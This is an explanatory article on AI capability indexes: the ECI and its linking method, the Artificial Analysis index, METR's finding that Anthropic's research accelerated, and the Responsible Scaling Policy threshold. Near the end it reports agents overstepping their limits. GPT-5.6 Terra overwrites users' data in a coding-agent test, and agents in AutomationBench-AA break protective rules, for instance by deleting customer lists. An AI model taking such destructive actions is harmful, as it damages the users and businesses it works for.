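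The oldest and newest models rarely have a useful test in common, because a test that suits one is too hard or too easy for the other. Models in between can link their scores. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A later model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and we set the easy one at 120, the old model is at 120 and the later model at 140. The hard benchmark must then be at 150 and the new model at 160. That puts the new model 40 points above the old one, even though they have no test in common.

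An error in one score affects the estimates further along the same chain. If the later model's developer had trained it specifically for the hard benchmark and raised its score to 50%, the hard benchmark would appear at 140 and the new model at 150. Ho and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

As in the Rasch model, the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 160 isn't 7% more capable than one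 at 150, just as 16°C isn't 7% hotter than 15°C.

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with the scores:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

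The top two scores are too close to separate. Top scores are also hard to estimate because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, which leaves little data on how difficult those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates this difficulty.

### A fixed weighted average

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, needs no statistical model. It is a weighted average of nine tests, with the weights listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

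| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index. AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from simulated business projects, produces an Elo rating, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points.

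In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Artificial Analysis's results with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, and its much cheaper Muse Ember scored 36.

A reader who cares only about coding can reweight the average, and adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores. With the ECI, every new result slightly changes the whole fit. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one Epoch AI table and 153.1 in a later one.

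But a fixed average needs every model to take every test, and it can't go above 100. When models master the tests, the company has to replace them, and the scores start again on a new scale. Aigazine reported results from version 3.0 of the index. A month or so later, version 4.0 swapped three tests that the best models had largely mastered for harder ones:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
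| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

The new tests also reversed the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, but the difference does not measure progress because the two versions use different tests.

### Finding a change of pace

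Because the ECI covers many years on one scale, researchers can use it to look for accelerations in AI progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models, estimated from the data where the lines met, and compared their slopes. The slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. On the ECI's scale, Epoch AI estimates that scores rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after.

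Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If there is a one-in-five chance that a real doubling has happened, and the method always detects one, then only about 40% of its alarms are real. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm.

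Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents evidence that progress sped up in 2024 on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The paper compares how well eight kinds of growth curve predicted later results. On these three metrics, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, a steeper one for models that reason before they answer and another for those that don't. The three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth metric, built from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit code for those problems and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions.

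Changing the scale's zero point or unit doesn't affect the ratio between two rates of progress, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does. For example, if overestimated difficulties made gaps above 150 look 30% wider than equal gaps below it, steady progress would look 1.3 times as fast once models passed 150.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on November 5, and its main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with public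 ECI scores.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures, all relative to the pace before October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

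The overall judgment concerns well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

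Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public can't see most of the index's benchmarks or most of the basis for the judgment about causes.

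Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress would require much more than doubling research work. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose better methods used to supply 60 of every 100 points of progress and compute supplied the other 40. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total to 200 requires 160 points from methods, so they must improve 2.7 times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so that work must increase about sevenfold.

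Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff estimated as high as 12 in informal polls, though METR gave the polls little weight. The result depends heavily on the assumption that progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work. If it grew with the 0.7 power instead, a fourfold increase would be enough.

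### A lasting speed-up, a late start or a jump

The writer nostalgebraist gives another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In the public ECI, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. In 2024, agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

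A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores, using only the first and last model in each period, supports part of this argument:

| Best score | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.7 times |
| Any company | 14.8 points a year | 18.2 points a year | 1.2 times |

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind the leader, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the leading model. Some of its acceleration therefore came from catching up. These ratios are also imprecise. Anthropic's speed-up is 1.4 times if Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of its 90% interval and 2.1 times if it is at the top.

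OpenAI's later scores fit nostalgebraist's account less well. The company's best score rose by 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, compared with 13 in the year before, which looks like a second acceleration. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored no higher than the April model, and extending the period to July lowers the rate to 15 points a year.

A third possibility is a single jump, followed by growth at the earlier rate. Anthropic's trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at that rate, while Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above it. A forecast that assumes a jump of 6 points and then 14 points a year gives a gain of 34 points in two years, while one that assumes a lasting rate of 28 points a year gives 56.

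Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support the single-jump account, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a 1.63-fold speed-up in the trend also fits well. Some speed-up at Anthropic therefore seems fairly certain, but the published scores can't establish that the pace of progress doubled or that AI caused most of the speed-up.

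### A rate of progress as a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more powerful, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
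2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

The threshold is about speed, so a company can cross it while its current models are fairly safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

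The 95% interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, with the threshold of 2 near its middle, so the measurement can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it determined which side of the threshold Anthropic reported to the public.

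In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings showed it had already done so. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

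The word "expects" in the first condition made this possible. It lets the company act before enough scores exist to show a doubling, which is useful for a warning because an acceleration can take months to detect, but it also makes the threshold depend on internal forecasts that outsiders can't check. The choice of baseline is also a matter of judgment. On the public scores, twice Anthropic's earlier rate would be about 26 points a year, and twice the industry's would be about 30. Anthropic's rate up to June 2026 was 22, below both.

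### How well the index predicts time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and capability explained 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). The median for single benchmarks was 62%. The formula for the horizon in minutes is $e^{3.69C-4.58}$, where $C$ is on their original scale. It gives these predictions:

| Model | Predicted horizon | METR's original estimate |
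|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 5.4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 181 min | 138 min |

All four are within a factor of about 1.5, which is good given that few of the benchmarks contain long tasks. But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be closely correlated, so the 85% makes the link look stronger than it is. A better test is whether the index predicts which of two models from the same period has the longer horizon, but there is too little data to judge that well.

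By the same formula, a horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points. The trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models corresponds to a doubling time of about four months, close to the 129 days measured on METR's own tasks. If the rate of progress in ECI points really doubled, horizons would double every two months, at the fast end of the interval METR reported in November for its new task suite.

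Some analysts, including Naam, use combined scores to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a statistician's attempt to do this for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, using AECI values read off a published graph. Such estimates can fill gaps, but they add no evidence about how models perform on long tasks. If models kept improving on short questions but stopped improving on week-long projects, the estimated horizons would keep rising.

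Changing the set of tests can also change these estimates. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic based the AECI score on 11 tests instead of the usual 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the earlier models' values also shifted slightly, so the conversion to time horizons had to be recalculated.

### Uneven abilities

A single capability score works only to the extent that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, which is mostly the case. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. In an Epoch AI analysis, a second dimension, which the author called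 "Claudiness", separated models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

Suppose two benchmarks, one for coding and one for vision, both have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. One model has an ability of 150 in both subjects, so it scores 73% on each benchmark. Another has an ability of 160 in coding and 140 in vision, so it scores 88% and 50%. The single capability score that best fits the second model is 148, two points below the first model's, even though the second model's two abilities are 20 points apart, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

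The mix of benchmarks determines which kinds of model score higher. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. Including five coding benchmarks that test much the same skill similarly gives that skill extra weight. Epoch AI now draws on 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which are better guides for someone who needs only one of those skills.

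### Average scores and severe errors

Like the percentage scores it combines, the ECI does not reflect how severe errors are. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra have nearly the same ECI (158.7 and 158.9), but Terra overwrote users' data about 1.6 times as often in OpenAI's test of coding agents.

The ECI doesn't account for consistency either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar ECI scores, 161.6 and 161.1, but Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on almost three times as many Thinkingbox tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol.

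Rare errors have very little influence on the index, even when they lower a benchmark score. The fitting procedure minimises the sum of squared differences between expected and actual scores. If a model's expected score is 99% and its actual score is 99.9%, the squared difference is less than a hundredth of that for a ten-point miss, so it barely affects the model's estimated capability. For an agent that pays invoices, the same difference means one wrong payment in a thousand instead of one in a hundred.

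The Artificial Analysis index penalises some harmful actions. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out tasks across simulated business software such as email and sales systems, and an agent that breaks a protective rule gets no credit for that task, however much of the work it completed. But the test makes up only 5% of the index, so breaking a rule in a tenth of the tasks lowers a model's overall score by at most half a point, which the model could make up by scoring just over three percentage points higher on FrontierCode. Sending an unwanted email lowers the score as much as deleting a customer list if both break a rule, and neither lowers it if the agent would have scored zero on the task anyway.
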